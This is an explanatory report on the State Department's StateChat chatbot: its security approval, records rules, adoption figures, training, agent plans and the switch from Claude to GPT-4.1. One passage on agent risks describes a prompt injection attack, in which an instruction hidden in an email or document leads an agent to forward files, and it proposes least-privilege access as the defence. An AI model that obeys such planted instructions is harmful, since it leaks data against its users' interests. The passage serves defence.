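The official's decision is called the authority to operate. Butler and Douglas, in a field guide for software teams, describe it as a management decision in which the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. An approved system can therefore still have known weaknesses, but someone senior has reviewed them and decided that the system is worth the risk.

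The State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual gives this power to the chief information officer, except for certain intelligence systems. Kelly Fletcher holds that post and has also been one of StateChat's main public advocates. Federal agencies often combine the two roles, on the theory that the person who accepts a risk should understand what the agency gains from it. Since the Center for Analytics moved into Fletcher's bureau, Fletcher has both overseen the team that builds StateChat and held the power to approve its security.

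### What the "High" level means

Federal standards sort systems into three levels according to the harm that could follow if information leaked, was altered, or became unavailable. The harm would be limited at the low level, serious at the moderate level, and "severe or catastrophic" at the high level. If the levels for leaks, alteration and unavailability differ, the highest applies to the whole system.

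A cable can be unclassified and still belong near the top of this scale. For example, an embassy might report what a local activist said in private about the government. If the cable leaked, the activist could go to prison or be killed. A system that holds many such unclassified reports needs strong protection.

"High" is the highest rating for ordinary government systems and is unrelated to the classification levels "secret" and "top secret". Secret information needs separate networks and approval. According to the department's purchase document, Palantir's software is also certified for secret-level data, but that does not extend StateChat's approval to classified material.

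### Why approval took a year

Smith confirms that StateChat is approved at the High level, but no public account breaks down the year the approval took. The StratML version gives some reasons. The department chose the most demanding level from the start, which made the early work more complicated. It also had to decide how to apply existing rules to new questions, including how staff could safely build their own tools on the same platform. The department found no ready-made method for doing this, but concluded that established professions such as security, privacy and records management could solve the problems if they worked together.

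Some of the delay may have had little to do with AI. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a paper on military software from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports complaints that the federal approval process is slow, duplicative and ineffective. If civilian agencies have the same problems, a simpler product might also have taken many months to approve.

However, some of the work may already have been done when the department started. The Justice Department's *Privacy Impact Assessment EOUSA/USA Palantir Data Analytic Platform* describes a Palantir cloud service for federal customers that is built for the High level. An agency that uses a cloud service the government has already assessed can usually rely on part of that assessment. If StateChat runs on this service, the department spent most of its year on its own part of the system, and an agency that builds everything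 itself should allow more time.

### What the conditional approval allowed

The alpha results helped the team win the conditional approval that let it move on to beta. Such approvals normally come with restrictions or with deadlines for fixing known weaknesses. The department has not described the conditions placed on StateChat.

It is also unclear when the conditional period ended. If the year began with the alpha test in May 2024, the final approval came around May 2025, months after the launch. It could have come before the launch if the security work started in 2023, when the team was already developing AI tools. Graviss wrote in September 2024 that the department had tested a generative AI model and was keeping it safe for sensitive but unclassified information. So staff could probably use such information in StateChat by then, even if final approval was still pending.

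A conditional approval saves time but adds risk, because it lets real users, and perhaps real sensitive data, into a system before the security work is complete. The official who signs it should be able to say which weaknesses remain and how the agency will limit the damage if someone exploits them.

### What a lower level would have ruled out

The High approval allowed the department to connect StateChat to cables, internal reports and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. Without it, the StratML version says, staff could have used the chatbot only with material that was neither classified nor sensitive. For example, they could have asked it to summarise a newspaper article but not an embassy cable about it.

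A restriction like that would exclude a lot of material, judging by rules elsewhere in government. HHS, the federal health department, made ChatGPT available to all its divisions, but with limits much like the Interior Department's. At the State Department, a ban on internal discussion from before a decision would by itself exclude many draft memos and policy papers.

Other agencies may not need the High level. The general federal rule for controlled unclassified information sets the moderate level as the minimum for protecting its confidentiality, and many agencies handle such information on moderate systems. The department's all-or-nothing description probably reflects its own data and rules. The General Services Administration's shared chatbot service for federal agencies, USAi, runs in a cloud environment approved at the moderate level, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)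 USAi* (2026). An agency that works mainly with moderate-level information could save time by aiming for that level, but it would have to be sure of its future needs, because moving up later means more controls and another assessment.

### The privacy assessment

A secure system can still misuse personal information, so privacy needs its own review. The State Department defines a privacy impact assessment as an analysis of how a system handles information that identifies people. It checks that the handling follows the law and department policy, and examines the risks to those people.

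An agency knows in advance what personal information most databases will hold, because the designers choose the fields. Employees can type anything into a chatbot, so assessors have to plan for information that nobody asked them to provide. For example, a consular officer might paste in a passport number or a medical history, and a manager might ask for help with a difficult appraisal.

The department carried out a privacy impact assessment of its generative AI platform and counts this among the new problems it had to solve. HHS handled the same problem mainly by requiring users to keep personal information out of ChatGPT, which is simpler but depends on every employee remembering the rule. Even a trial can call for an assessment, as when FHFA, which regulates housing finance, wrote its March 2026 assessment because it planned to test USAi on several tasks.

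### When is a chat a federal record?

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve evidence of what they do and decide, and to destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. When the department built StateChat, it had to work out for itself how the Act applied to a chatbot. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies government-wide guidance in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* on 21 August 2026, a month after the playbook.

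The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* starts from the principle that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. What matters is what happens to the material afterwards. An agency should consider whether staff relied on it for a decision, shared it, used it in official business or saved it in an agency system. The guidance does not discuss StateChat, but its examples would apply roughly as follows:

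| Material | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A research question and an answer that the employee never uses | Not a record |
| A chat history kept only to jog the employee's memory | Not a record |
| A meeting summary that the employee sends to colleagues | A record |
| A log of an employee's chats that the department uses in an investigation | A record |
| A cable that StateChat helped to draft | A record, under the same rules as any other cable |
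| StateChat's own code, where the department or its contractors wrote it | A record |
| The commercial language model behind it | Not a record |

The department may destroy a record that it needs for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial reasons, once the record is no longer useful. It may also destroy a record used to create a later one, such as a draft with colleagues' comments, once the later record exists.

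These rules make the prototype's 24-hour deletion look reasonable for idle questions but risky for anything else. If an employee relied on an answer to make a decision and did not save it elsewhere, the evidence would be gone by the time anyone asked about the decision. The State Department also needs a way to turn off automatic deletion, because its own rules forbid staff to destroy records during a lawsuit, investigation or audit until the department's lawyers lift the hold.

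Keeping everything would avoid these problems but increase the privacy risk. The National Archives leaves each agency to decide what counts as a record, based on its own work. In its example, an agency whose staff use AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act may decide that they must keep the prompts, because it might later have to explain the search in court. Employees therefore need to recognise when a casual chat has become part of official business, and training has to cover this as well as how to write a good prompt.

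The same guidance applies to StateChat's tests. The National Archives treats documents about testing AI tools as records already covered by a retention schedule, so the department should have kept the test scores it has not published.

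## How did use grow from 150 testers to 62,000 employees?

Once StateChat had its conditional security approval, the State Department could offer it to ordinary staff. It grew from about 150 users to 8,000 in five months of beta testing, and had passed 62,000 by June 2026.

Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, said in a September 2025 talk that before the launch she had worried about what would happen if 15,000 people logged on the next day. They didn't, and she said she had "wildly underestimated" how much training and conversation people would need before they used the tool. The talk is available on *ICYMI*, a podcast from ACT-IAC, a group that connects government and industry technologists.

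### The user figures, May 2024 to June 2026

Most of the totals below come from the playbook. Officials gave the others in interviews and talks, including those covered in Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025) and FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026).

| Date | Users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
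| Alpha test, from May 2024 | About 150 | Smith |
| End of the five-month beta | 8,000 | Smith |
| September 2024 | 10,000 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Start of the first quarter after launch | 12,000 | Smith |
| End of that quarter | 23,000 | Smith |
| September 2025 | 45,000 to 50,000 | Government Executive |
| April 2026 | About 58,000 | FedScoop |
| June 2026 | More than 62,000 | Smith |

StateChat grew from 12,000 to 23,000 users in one quarter, which could have ended at any time between late November 2024 and early March 2025 because the launch date is uncertain. It gained about 3,700 new users a month during that quarter, compared with 1,600 a month during beta and roughly 2,000 a month between April and June 2026.

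Another 4,000 people joined between the end of beta and the start of that quarter. The playbook allows four to six weeks for a launch, so they may have joined during that time.

Fletcher's smaller figures, 300 early users and then 3,000 beta testers, may be counts taken before the number of users reached 8,000. The 3,000 may instead have been the number of heavy users. Fletcher said her beta testers "used the thing all day, every day", which is unlikely to have been true of all 8,000.

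### How the department widened access

Staff who wanted to join the beta filled in an automated form and logged in with their department credentials. According to the StratML version of the playbook, the State Department admitted them in waves, which let the team learn from one group and prepare introductory material before the next arrived. The slower pace also reduced the risk of exhausting the users or the team.

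Everyone in the beta had therefore volunteered, which probably helps explain the quiet launch. The keenest employees already had access, and many of the rest had either ignored the form or never heard of it. The department had to persuade them in other ways.

The team was also open about the tool's faults. It repeatedly told users and senior officials that StateChat was obviously in beta. An employee who expects slow uploads is less likely to give up after the first one. The team explained which features it was building and why, and which requests it had decided not to pursue.

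The department kept the alpha test's office hour, feedback button, newsletter and Teams discussion group, and added basic guides, satisfaction surveys, intranet announcements and leadership presentations. It advises other agencies to plan this support around different types of user and their problems. The playbook's phrase for this approach, quoted by Nextgov/FCW, is "meet users where they are". For example, a diplomat twelve time zones from Washington may never attend an office hour but can still press a feedback button.

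The team also learned from users' prompts. Matthew Graviss, then the chief data and AI officer, said his staff could analyse "tens of thousands" of prompts to see how the heaviest users worked, and turn the results into training material, MeriTalk reports. The consultancy Deloitte helped to analyse the prompts and the chatbot's answers, according to Nextgov/FCW. An agency that copies this method should tell its staff that colleagues and contractors may read their prompts, because people who only find out later might stop using the tool for anything delicate.

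### How Thunderdome worked

Users made more requests than the team could meet. To choose between them, the team held an exercise called Thunderdome, presumably after the fighting arena in a 1985 *Mad Max* film. The State Department describes five steps in the StratML version:

1. The team collected comments from feedback forms, satisfaction surveys, office hours and its own observation of users. It used several sources so that the loudest people would not decide everything.
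2. It sorted the comments, looked for requests that kept coming up, and turned them into a list of possible features.
3. In a focused session, participants shortened the list. They considered whether engineers could build each feature, whether it fitted the department's goals and how much difference it would make.
4. Users voted on the features that remained.
5. The team turned the result into a general plan, usually covering six months, and published it.

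The first Thunderdome exercise drew on six feedback channels, about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users. It produced a six-month plan for the ten features users had requested most. The StratML version doesn't list these features or give a date for the exercise.

Users voted after the list was shortened, so they chose only among features that the team could realistically build. But the people in the session could drop a popular idea before anyone voted on it. The department published its reasons along with its choices, which made such omissions easier to notice and challenge.

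Thunderdome was less useful for learning about people who did not use the tool. If the first round took place near the end of beta, 800 responses would represent about one user in ten, a respectable number. But people who answer a survey about a chatbot tend to be interested in it, and all 22 interviewees were heavy users. An employee who had tried StateChat once and given up would have had little influence on the plan. This mattered less during beta, when the team was improving the tool for volunteers, than after the launch, when it needed to win over everyone else. An agency could correct for this gap by also interviewing a few dozen people who had stopped using the tool or never started.

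### When beta could end

The beta could end once StateChat was stable, users liked it and kept returning, and support staff and leaders were ready for a larger audience. The team measured user satisfaction with surveys, interviews and usage data, including how often prompts succeeded.

The department did not treat popularity as enough, because a chatbot that 8,000 volunteers liked could still fail at launch if it crashed under the extra load or if nobody was free to answer newcomers' questions. Fletcher's worry about 15,000 people logging on in one day covered both risks.

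### Training 55,000 people

The department advertised StateChat on its staff home page, with a logo, but many employees still did not start using it. In 2025, one of the intended users asked Fletcher whether staff were allowed to use the chatbot. The confusion is understandable, because the department had separate guidance on public AI tools and an employee could easily have assumed that the same limits applied to StateChat.

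Training and targeted communications were part of the plan that the Technology Modernization Fund agreed to pay for. By October 2026 the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years. Public accounts mention several kinds of training:

- AI.State, the department's internal training site, offered material based on the habits of heavy users.
- Trainers visited embassies and showed diplomats which functions could help most with their work.
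- The department's 2025 data and AI plan promised hands-on workshops, simulations of real situations and AI lessons within diplomats' regular education, according to MeriTalk.

Fletcher called the training "very detailed and very focused". It was partly meant to teach people what the tool was for, since, as she put it, "it's not an encyclopedia". Those lessons have to vary with the job, because an officer who summarises political cables and a manager who looks up leave rules would make different mistakes with a chatbot and need different examples.

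The department has not published how many people took each kind of training or how long it lasted, so the total may count someone who watched a short video the same as someone who spent a day in a workshop. The training total is also lower than the number of users four months earlier. If both totals count each person once, at least 7,000 people have used StateChat without any of this training. These users are a particular concern because department policy requires a person to check everything the chatbot produces.

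Even trained staff may not know enough. According to the Nextgov/FCW summary of the October 2026 webcast, employees who are familiar with the tool are not necessarily confident using it, and they still need to know when to question its answers. The US Army has a similar problem. Kris Saling, one of its chief technology officers, told PYMNTS that the Army had worked out how to spread AI quickly but not how to train people quickly to use it responsibly.

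### Support from leaders

Graviss told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that "leadership attention can really drive adoption." He gave the example of his meetings with Fletcher and the head of cybersecurity every week or two. In another interview with Nextgov/FCW, he said that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spent time learning about the AI tools before appearing at the public event that June. Uzra Zeya, an under secretary, was also an early champion, and her team had used an AI research assistant since February 2023, according to MeriTalk.

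Such support can get offices to cooperate and reassure employees that they are allowed to use AI. But Blinken left office in January 2025, and Graviss left the department the following month, as Government Executive reports. Much of StateChat's growth came after that. The rollout evidently did not depend on one secretary or one chief AI officer, although Fletcher stayed in her post throughout.

### What does "98% adoption" mean?

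The Technology Modernization Fund writes on its project page that StateChat has reached 62,000 employees "at 98% adoption across global posts". Those employees are about 78% of the workforce of 80,000, so the 98% cannot be the share of the whole workforce that uses StateChat.

In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said that people were using StateChat in over 98% of the department's 270 missions and posts, according to FedScoop. This percentage counts locations rather than employees, and it leaves about five locations without StateChat. In *State Department Shares GenAI Playbook to Guide Federal AI Adoption*, Bordoloi (2026) also attributes a figure of 98% of diplomatic posts to the playbook.

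The figure is good evidence that StateChat works around the world, including in places with poor connections, but it is little help in estimating how many people at each post use it. The department hasn't published a minimum number of users for a post to count, so an embassy with one user may count the same as one where everyone uses it.

The share of employees who use StateChat is also uncertain, because the total to compare with is unclear. In her 2025 talk, Fletcher said that about 100,000 people use the department's technology, but that the department had rolled the chatbot out to 80,000. PYMNTS later described a rollout to roughly 100,000 employees. If the larger number is the right total, 62% of the people who could use StateChat have done so. Fletcher did not explain the difference between her two figures, but it may come from contractors or others who have accounts but are not on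 the staff.

### How many people use it regularly?

The department has not said publicly whether a "user" is someone who has signed in once or someone who returns every week. The total probably counts everyone who has ever used StateChat, since each published figure is higher than the one before. If so, it may include people who have since left the department, such as some of the staff it laid off in 2025.

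The clearest figure on regular use comes from spring 2025, when a department official said on a panel covered by FedScoop that StateChat averaged about 10,000 users a week and had received roughly 3 million prompts since its launch. At least 23,000 people had probably used it by then, so fewer than half were active in an average week. Depending on the launch date, the 3 million prompts work out to roughly 10 to 20 per active user per week, or two to four each working day.

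If the same proportion held in June 2026, about 27,000 people, or a third of the workforce, would have been using StateChat each week. The number could be higher, because the department had added functions and trained many more people by then. It could also be lower, because later users were probably less enthusiastic than the first volunteers.

Regular use may be well below the headline total of 62,000 employees. The Technology Modernization Fund estimates that users save 20,000 hours every week, at an average of two hours each, which would correspond to only 10,000 people. The estimate covers only the most common uses, so it is not a count of active users, but 62,000 regular users would save far more time at that rate.

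Another agency would do better to target weekly users than total users. An all-staff email with a link can raise the total, but people will return each week only if the tool is useful to them or their managers insist on it.

### Which methods caused the growth?

The rise to 62,000 employees shows that the department's approach as a whole did not fail, but not which parts of it worked. The department used all its methods at about the same time on the same workforce. It has not described any group of employees who had access to StateChat without the training, the newsletter or the encouragement from leaders.

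StateChat had also improved a great deal since the sparse alpha version. By January 2026, staff could make custom versions of the chatbot for particular tasks, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. Some people may have started using it because it had become more useful, and would have done so without training.

Interest in AI was also growing outside the department. PYMNTS reports that federal agencies listed 2,133 uses of AI in 2024 and more than 2,500 in the next count. Some of StateChat's growth would probably have happened with much less effort from the department, as employees got used to chatbots at home and heard about them from colleagues.

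The best evidence for any single method is for the training sessions at embassies. According to FedScoop, Fletcher said the department could see how use at an embassy changed after a session, and that it grew by "orders of magnitude". That literally means at least a hundredfold, but the number of users can't have risen that much at a typical embassy, because more than half the department's workforce had already used the tool by September 2025. She may have meant the number of prompts, or embassies where almost nobody had used StateChat before, or she may have been speaking loosely.

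A large increase after a training session is still a good sign, and it fits Fletcher's view that people needed far more training than she had expected. But the embassies that received sessions may have been the ones that asked for them, and Fletcher did not say whether use stayed high after the trainers left. The department already tracks use at each embassy, so it could settle much of this cheaply by choosing at random which embassies to train first and comparing them a few months later with those still waiting.

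## What do employees do with StateChat and the tools around it?

Most of the uses officials have described are ordinary office work. Employees use StateChat to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyse cables, according to Reuters reporters Satter and Pamuk. They also use it to translate documents and look up the department's rules. Fletcher said in 2025 that the idea was largely "to reduce administrative toil", Government Executive reported.

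### Everyday uses

Department policy requires employees to check the results of these tasks, and some are much easier to check than others. An officer who attended a meeting can turn rough notes into a draft cable and quickly see whether StateChat has made a tentative remark sound like a promise. A summary of thirty old cables is harder to check, because the officer asked for it to avoid reading them all. A sensible compromise is to check the summary against the two or three cables that matter most.

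Translation is the hardest use to check for someone who doesn't know the language. A consular officer could use StateChat to find out what a letter is about, but should ask a colleague who reads the language before making a decision that depends on the letter's exact wording.

Staff can also make custom versions of StateChat for tasks they do often. Each version keeps its instructions, so users don't have to explain the task each time. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes a StateChat-based assistant that helps managers write job descriptions for civil servants. One office started it, and several others are now adapting it.

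### How StateChat answers a question about the manual

Fletcher's example of a rules question was how to move a cat to Conakry, the capital of Guinea. The answer depends on the department's rules, which are set out in the Foreign Affairs Manual and its handbooks. A language model's training data may include parts of the manual, because much of it is on the public internet. But that data won't include changes made after the training cutoff, and the model may mix up the department's rules with another employer's.

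The department's tool for this is FAMsearch, which finds answers in the manual and handbooks. It used to have its own tab and now runs in the background of StateChat, Smith reports. The department does not appear to have published its design, but tools of this kind usually rely on a method called retrieval. The cat question would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software divides the manual into short passages and builds an index of them. Many systems also turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
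2. The employee types, "How do I move my cat with me to Conakry?"
3. The software compares the question with the index and picks out the closest passages. A search by meaning can find a rule about "pets" even if it never mentions cats.
4. The application sends those passages to the language model along with the question, and tells the model to base its answer on them.
5. The model writes a reply, and the application shows it with links to the passages.

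Fletcher described a cautious version of the last step, in which StateChat shows the employee every place in the department's policies that explains how to move a cat. The employee can then read the original text or ask for a summary. This makes the answer easy to check, which is the main advantage of retrieval over asking the model alone.

Retrieval can still go wrong if the software finds the wrong passage or only part of the right one. For example, the State Department's manual has a rule on promotions below a certain grade. A note above the rule limits it to the Foreign Service, and the rule ends with an exception. If the software retrieved the rule without the note, a civil servant might get a fluent answer, with a genuine link, based on a rule that didn't apply to them. If it left out the exception, even a diplomat could get the wrong answer.

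The employee may also need more than the manual. It can cover what the department pays for and which forms to file, but Guinea sets the rules for which animals may enter, and the airline for which it will carry.

Employees no longer have to know which tool to open now that FAMsearch is part of StateChat. But StateChat now has to detect when a question is about department rules. If it doesn't, the model may answer from its training in the same confident tone. An employee who gets an answer about the rules without a link to the manual should ask for the link.

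### The platform and its other tools

StateChat is one of several tools on the State Department's enterprise platform. The department wrote its contracts and security controls to cover more than the chatbot, so a team with a new idea can work with real department data, if it has permission, without arranging new contracts or controls.

The playbook's appendix lists other AI tools at the department, including the five below. The descriptions come from several sources, and the uses given for Prompter API are inferred partly from its name.

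| Tool | What it does | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Northstar | Collects, translates and summarises news and social media | Mainly public diplomacy officers, who work with foreign media and the public |
| SMART | Handles cables and other official correspondence, with AI to help sort and address them | Staff who write and send cables |
| Proving Ground | Provides a closed environment for building and testing AI tools | Technical specialists and other staff who want to build a tool |
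| Funhouse | Provides another such environment | The same groups |
| Prompter API | Probably lets other software send requests to a language model | Probably developers |

In June 2024, Blinken said Northstar could take in a million articles a day from about 200 countries, in more than 100 languages, according to MeriTalk. He added that it could do the same with social media, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Public Diplomacy Council of America (2025), an association of current and former public diplomacy professionals, gave the Northstar team an award for improving how the department monitors the media.

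Nobody can check a million translations a day, so it is safer to use Northstar to find stories than to quote its translations. An officer who sees a rumour spreading in local newspapers can open a few of the original articles before reporting it to Washington.

SMART had AI before StateChat existed in its present form. The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists models that pick out names and topics in cables and assess their tone. When someone writes a cable, the software also uses past cables to suggest who should receive it. These suggestions are useful for routine reports but could miss a new office. The playbook's entry for SMART may also cover newer functions.

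The Center for Analytics runs Proving Ground and Funhouse as self-service environments, according to The Foreign Service Journal. MeriTalk reports that the playbook says such environments are for both technical experts and "citizen developers", staff who build software without being professional programmers. It is unclear how Proving Ground and Funhouse differ, or what training someone needs before using them.

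An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. With an API for a language model, a bureau's database could send each new report to the model and store the summary, without anyone opening StateChat.

### The 120 projects built by staff

Staff have built more than 120 projects on the platform. The StratML version gives few examples, but it mentions crisis-management tools for urgent and life-threatening situations. The count doesn't show how many projects staff still use, and some may have been short experiments.

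The Foreign Service Journal article makes a good case for letting staff build their own tools. It argues that headquarters can't anticipate every job, and that employees without a suitable tool will find a commercial one outside the department's systems. Its main example involves Google's Gemini assistant, which is separate from StateChat and available to some staff through the department's Google Workspace. Teams at a hackathon, a short building contest, used Google's platform to make ten usable tools within hours.

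The article also responds to the objection that this approach leads to scattered tools and security risks, arguing that headquarters should run a shared platform with limits and let staff build within them. Fletcher expressed a similar view, saying "I love that people are building their own tools" because they do it in environments with security already in place. Isabel Rioja-Scott, the department's director for AI workforce enablement, was more cautious, saying the department still needed to write "rules of the road", FedScoop reported.

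A shared platform doesn't settle who will maintain a tool once it's built. Diplomats usually move every two or three years, so the person who built a popular assistant may have left by the time the rules it relies on change. According to the article, the tools it describes are not for high-stakes work, where an outdated answer could do more harm. The crisis tools are clearly for high-stakes work, so each should have a named owner and a date for its next test.

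### Did StateChat choose the promotion boards?

The most disputed use of StateChat concerns the Foreign Service Selection Boards, which review diplomats' records and rank the diplomats for promotion. The U.S. Code's *Establishment of selection boards* requires the secretary of state to set up the boards, and under the department's manual most promotions follow their rankings. The department promotes about 1,400 Foreign Service members each year, so the choice of board members affects many careers.

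In May 2025 the department postponed that year's boards, which were due to start on 27 May, and told already-selected members that it no longer needed them. The American Foreign Service Association (2025), the diplomats' professional association and union, objected at once. It said the department was violating its own rules and asked who would now put the boards together.

According to Satter and Pamuk, a cable of 9 June described a plan to have StateChat select Foreign Service officers by grade and skill code, a label for an employee's field of work. The department would then screen the list for problems such as disciplinary or security cases and use it to form the boards, whose members would still assess the candidates. A spokesperson said the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

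The department argued that this would be an "unbiased selection". The argument has some merit, because a fixed rule about grades and skills leaves officials less room to pick their friends. But the department had just dismissed a set of members without a public explanation, which made the argument less convincing. Officials could also remove people from the list during screening.

The main objection was legal, because the boards must include "a substantial number of women and members of minority groups" and the cable didn't mention either. The American Foreign Service Association said it was asking the department's leaders how they would meet this requirement, but it did not directly criticise the use of AI.

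The requirement was already vague. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that officials treated one woman on each board as enough to meet it. The officials said they had not written this definition down because they needed flexibility. Selecting members only by grade and skill code could easily produce a board with no women, unless someone checked the result.

A chatbot is also an odd choice for the job. A simple program can find everyone with the right grade and skill code and draw names at random, and anyone can inspect its code. A language model may choose differently each time, favour names near the top of a list, or vary its picks according to what a name suggests about someone's sex or background. These risks would be much smaller if StateChat only helped to write such a program, but it is unclear which method the department intended.

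The boards had started their reviews before the layoffs of 11 July, which came about a month after the cable, and the promotion lists were out by late August. The American Foreign Service Association complains in its *Statement on the 2025 Foreign Service Promotion Lists* (2025) that at least ten of the people promoted had just been laid off. Defense One's *The State Department laid them off, then it promoted them* (2025) explains that when the boards made their recommendations, they did not know who would lose their jobs. Neither account mentions StateChat.

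There is good evidence that the department planned to use StateChat to select the members, but not that it did. The department does not appear to have confirmed doing so or to have published the instructions it used.

The choice of board members may matter more in later years. For the 2025–26 cycle, the department added "fidelity", which includes "zealously executing" government policy, to the promotion criteria, according to Defense One. Board members could easily disagree about how to judge fidelity. An agency that uses AI for a similar task should at least keep the full list of eligible people, the instructions to the software and the reason for each removal, so that someone can check the selection later. Federal rules for high-impact uses of AI may require more.

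### From answering questions to taking action

The department now wants AI agents, which can carry out steps in other software. For example, a chatbot can tell employees how many days of leave they have left, but Fletcher also wants it to "put in my leave slip", which is done in a different system.

The department already has simpler software that acts without a person. The inventory describes a bot that updates about 300 contract awards a week in a federal purchasing database. Such a bot normally follows steps a programmer has fixed in advance. An agent uses a language model to decide what to do next, so it can handle unexpected cases but is harder to predict.

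The playbook names "agent orchestration" as the next direction, according to Smith. This means one system divides a job among several specialised agents and combines their work. In April 2026, FedScoop reported Ritualo's example of moving a diplomat to a new post, which may involve a dog or cat, children who need a school, and dozens of department systems.

For a family going to Conakry, for instance, one agent might prepare the travel request, a second arrange the shipping and a third find the rules for bringing a cat. The system directing them would give all three the same arrival date. If the cat could not travel that week, it would ask the family what to do.

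Fletcher wants to give staff a single chatbot for the department's administrative functions and group other agents by area of work. That would help staff who now have to find the right assistant for each problem. The 2024 inventory lists a support assistant for the logistics system and plans for a chatbot in other applications. By September 2025, the department was testing another chatbot for its medical patient portal.

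The department also plans to put agents "on top of older systems to buy us some time", as Fletcher said in early 2026. This could spare employees a lot of awkward forms while the department repairs its most expensive and fragile systems first. But the agents would still depend on the older systems, and any later change to one of those systems could break the agent built on it.

### What was working by October 2026?

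Officials have mostly described AI agents as something the department plans to use. Its 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any. Fletcher said early in 2026 that the department was "going to roll out agentic AI", but in April Ritualo still described it as "at an exploration stage".

The most concrete example is a cybersecurity agent in the department's closed test environment. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agent could sort through malware, or malicious software, on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, while a person needed four days. The department had not yet made the agent part of its staff's normal work. The comparison also covers only speed, which would not make up for missing a dangerous file that an analyst would have found.

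Peterson's October 2026 webcast was titled *Advancing AI from Answers to Actions*, but Nextgov/FCW's summary describes only a general shift towards more complex uses of AI and names no agent that staff were using. More than a year after Fletcher gave the leave example, no official appears to have said publicly that it works.

The technology is probably no longer the main obstacle. FedScoop's early 2026 report cited a September 2025 GAO finding that the best agent in one study completed only about 30% of software tasks by itself, but agents have improved a great deal since then. The department still has to connect agents to many old systems and decide what each agent may do.

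### Which risks are new?

Wrong actions are riskier than wrong answers because they take effect immediately, without anyone having to rely on them first. If StateChat gives the wrong leave balance, the employee may notice before filling in the form. If an agent files the wrong dates, a manager may approve them and the payroll system may process them before anyone sees the mistake.

Long jobs make this worse because each step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 67% of the time. A diplomat's move could easily take that many steps, so an agent needs to check its work along the way and stop when something looks wrong.

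Agents also give attackers more ways to do harm. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email or document, such as an order to forward certain files, and the agent might follow it. A chatbot that can only write text could be misled in the same way, but it could not send the files. The department can reduce this risk by giving each agent access only to the systems and actions it needs, so that an agent that handles leave requests, for example, cannot read cables.

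Nextgov/FCW's *When AI Takes Action*, a notice for another webcast, lists safeguards including controls on what an agent may do, continuous monitoring and a way to reverse its actions. Reversal works for a leave request but not for a message that someone outside the department has already read. So the department could let an agent file leave after one click of approval but require a person to read every outgoing message.

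Ritualo set a firmer limit for foreign policy, where agents may help test a policy for weaknesses but people will make the decisions. For other work, Ritualo said that employees will be responsible for the outcomes of what agents do, and that the department must be able to see what an agent decided and why. Otherwise, it would be unfair to hold employees responsible for actions they did not see.

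Even with good records, someone needs time to read them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department no longer considers constant human review practical after staff cuts. The State Department has also laid off staff, and the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, wants AI to help make up for lost workers. If the department uses agents this way, fewer people will have to review more automated actions. It should therefore include the hours spent checking each agent's work when it budgets for that agent, and start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

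## What happened when Anthropic's model was removed?

StateChat and the tools around it depend on language models from outside companies, and StateChat was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026. Within days, the State Department moved the chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older model from OpenAI.

The order came out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain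 risk. Nobody appears to have claimed that Claude caused problems in StateChat.

### The week of the switch

In a memo that Reuters saw, the department told its staff, "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI," and promised more information later, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also dropped Anthropic's products.

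The department removed Claude from its whole enterprise platform, not just the main chatbot. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the president's order, to move them to another government-approved model. The department has not said how many assistants this involved.

Choosing a new model for an assistant may take a minute, but checking that the assistant still works takes longer. Suppose an office had an assistant that turned rough notes into job descriptions, and had adjusted the instructions until Claude got the length and layout right. GPT-4.1 might follow the same instructions differently, leave out a required section or add duties that weren't in the notes. The assistant's owner would need to run old notes through the new version and compare the results with Claude's. Because Claude was no longer on the platform, the owner could do this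 only if someone had saved its earlier answers.

The department could probably have taken more time. Trump gave agencies that already used Anthropic's tools six months to phase them out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). That would have let the department test a replacement until late August. It moved quickly instead, and a spokesperson said it was "taking all necessary steps" to comply. A court suspended the president's order less than four weeks later, so the hurry proved unnecessary, though the department could not have known that in February.

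### Which models has StateChat used?

The department has changed models more often than most accounts of StateChat suggest.

| Period | Model behind StateChat |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An OpenAI model, chosen after the team had tried several |
| Spring 2025 | An OpenAI model supplied through Microsoft, exact version not public |
| By February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| From early March 2026 | GPT-4.1 |
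| December 2026 | Not public |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so StateChat used it for five months at most. The department's 2025 user survey closed a few days before the release, so StateChat changed models at least twice between the survey and the playbook that reports the survey's results.

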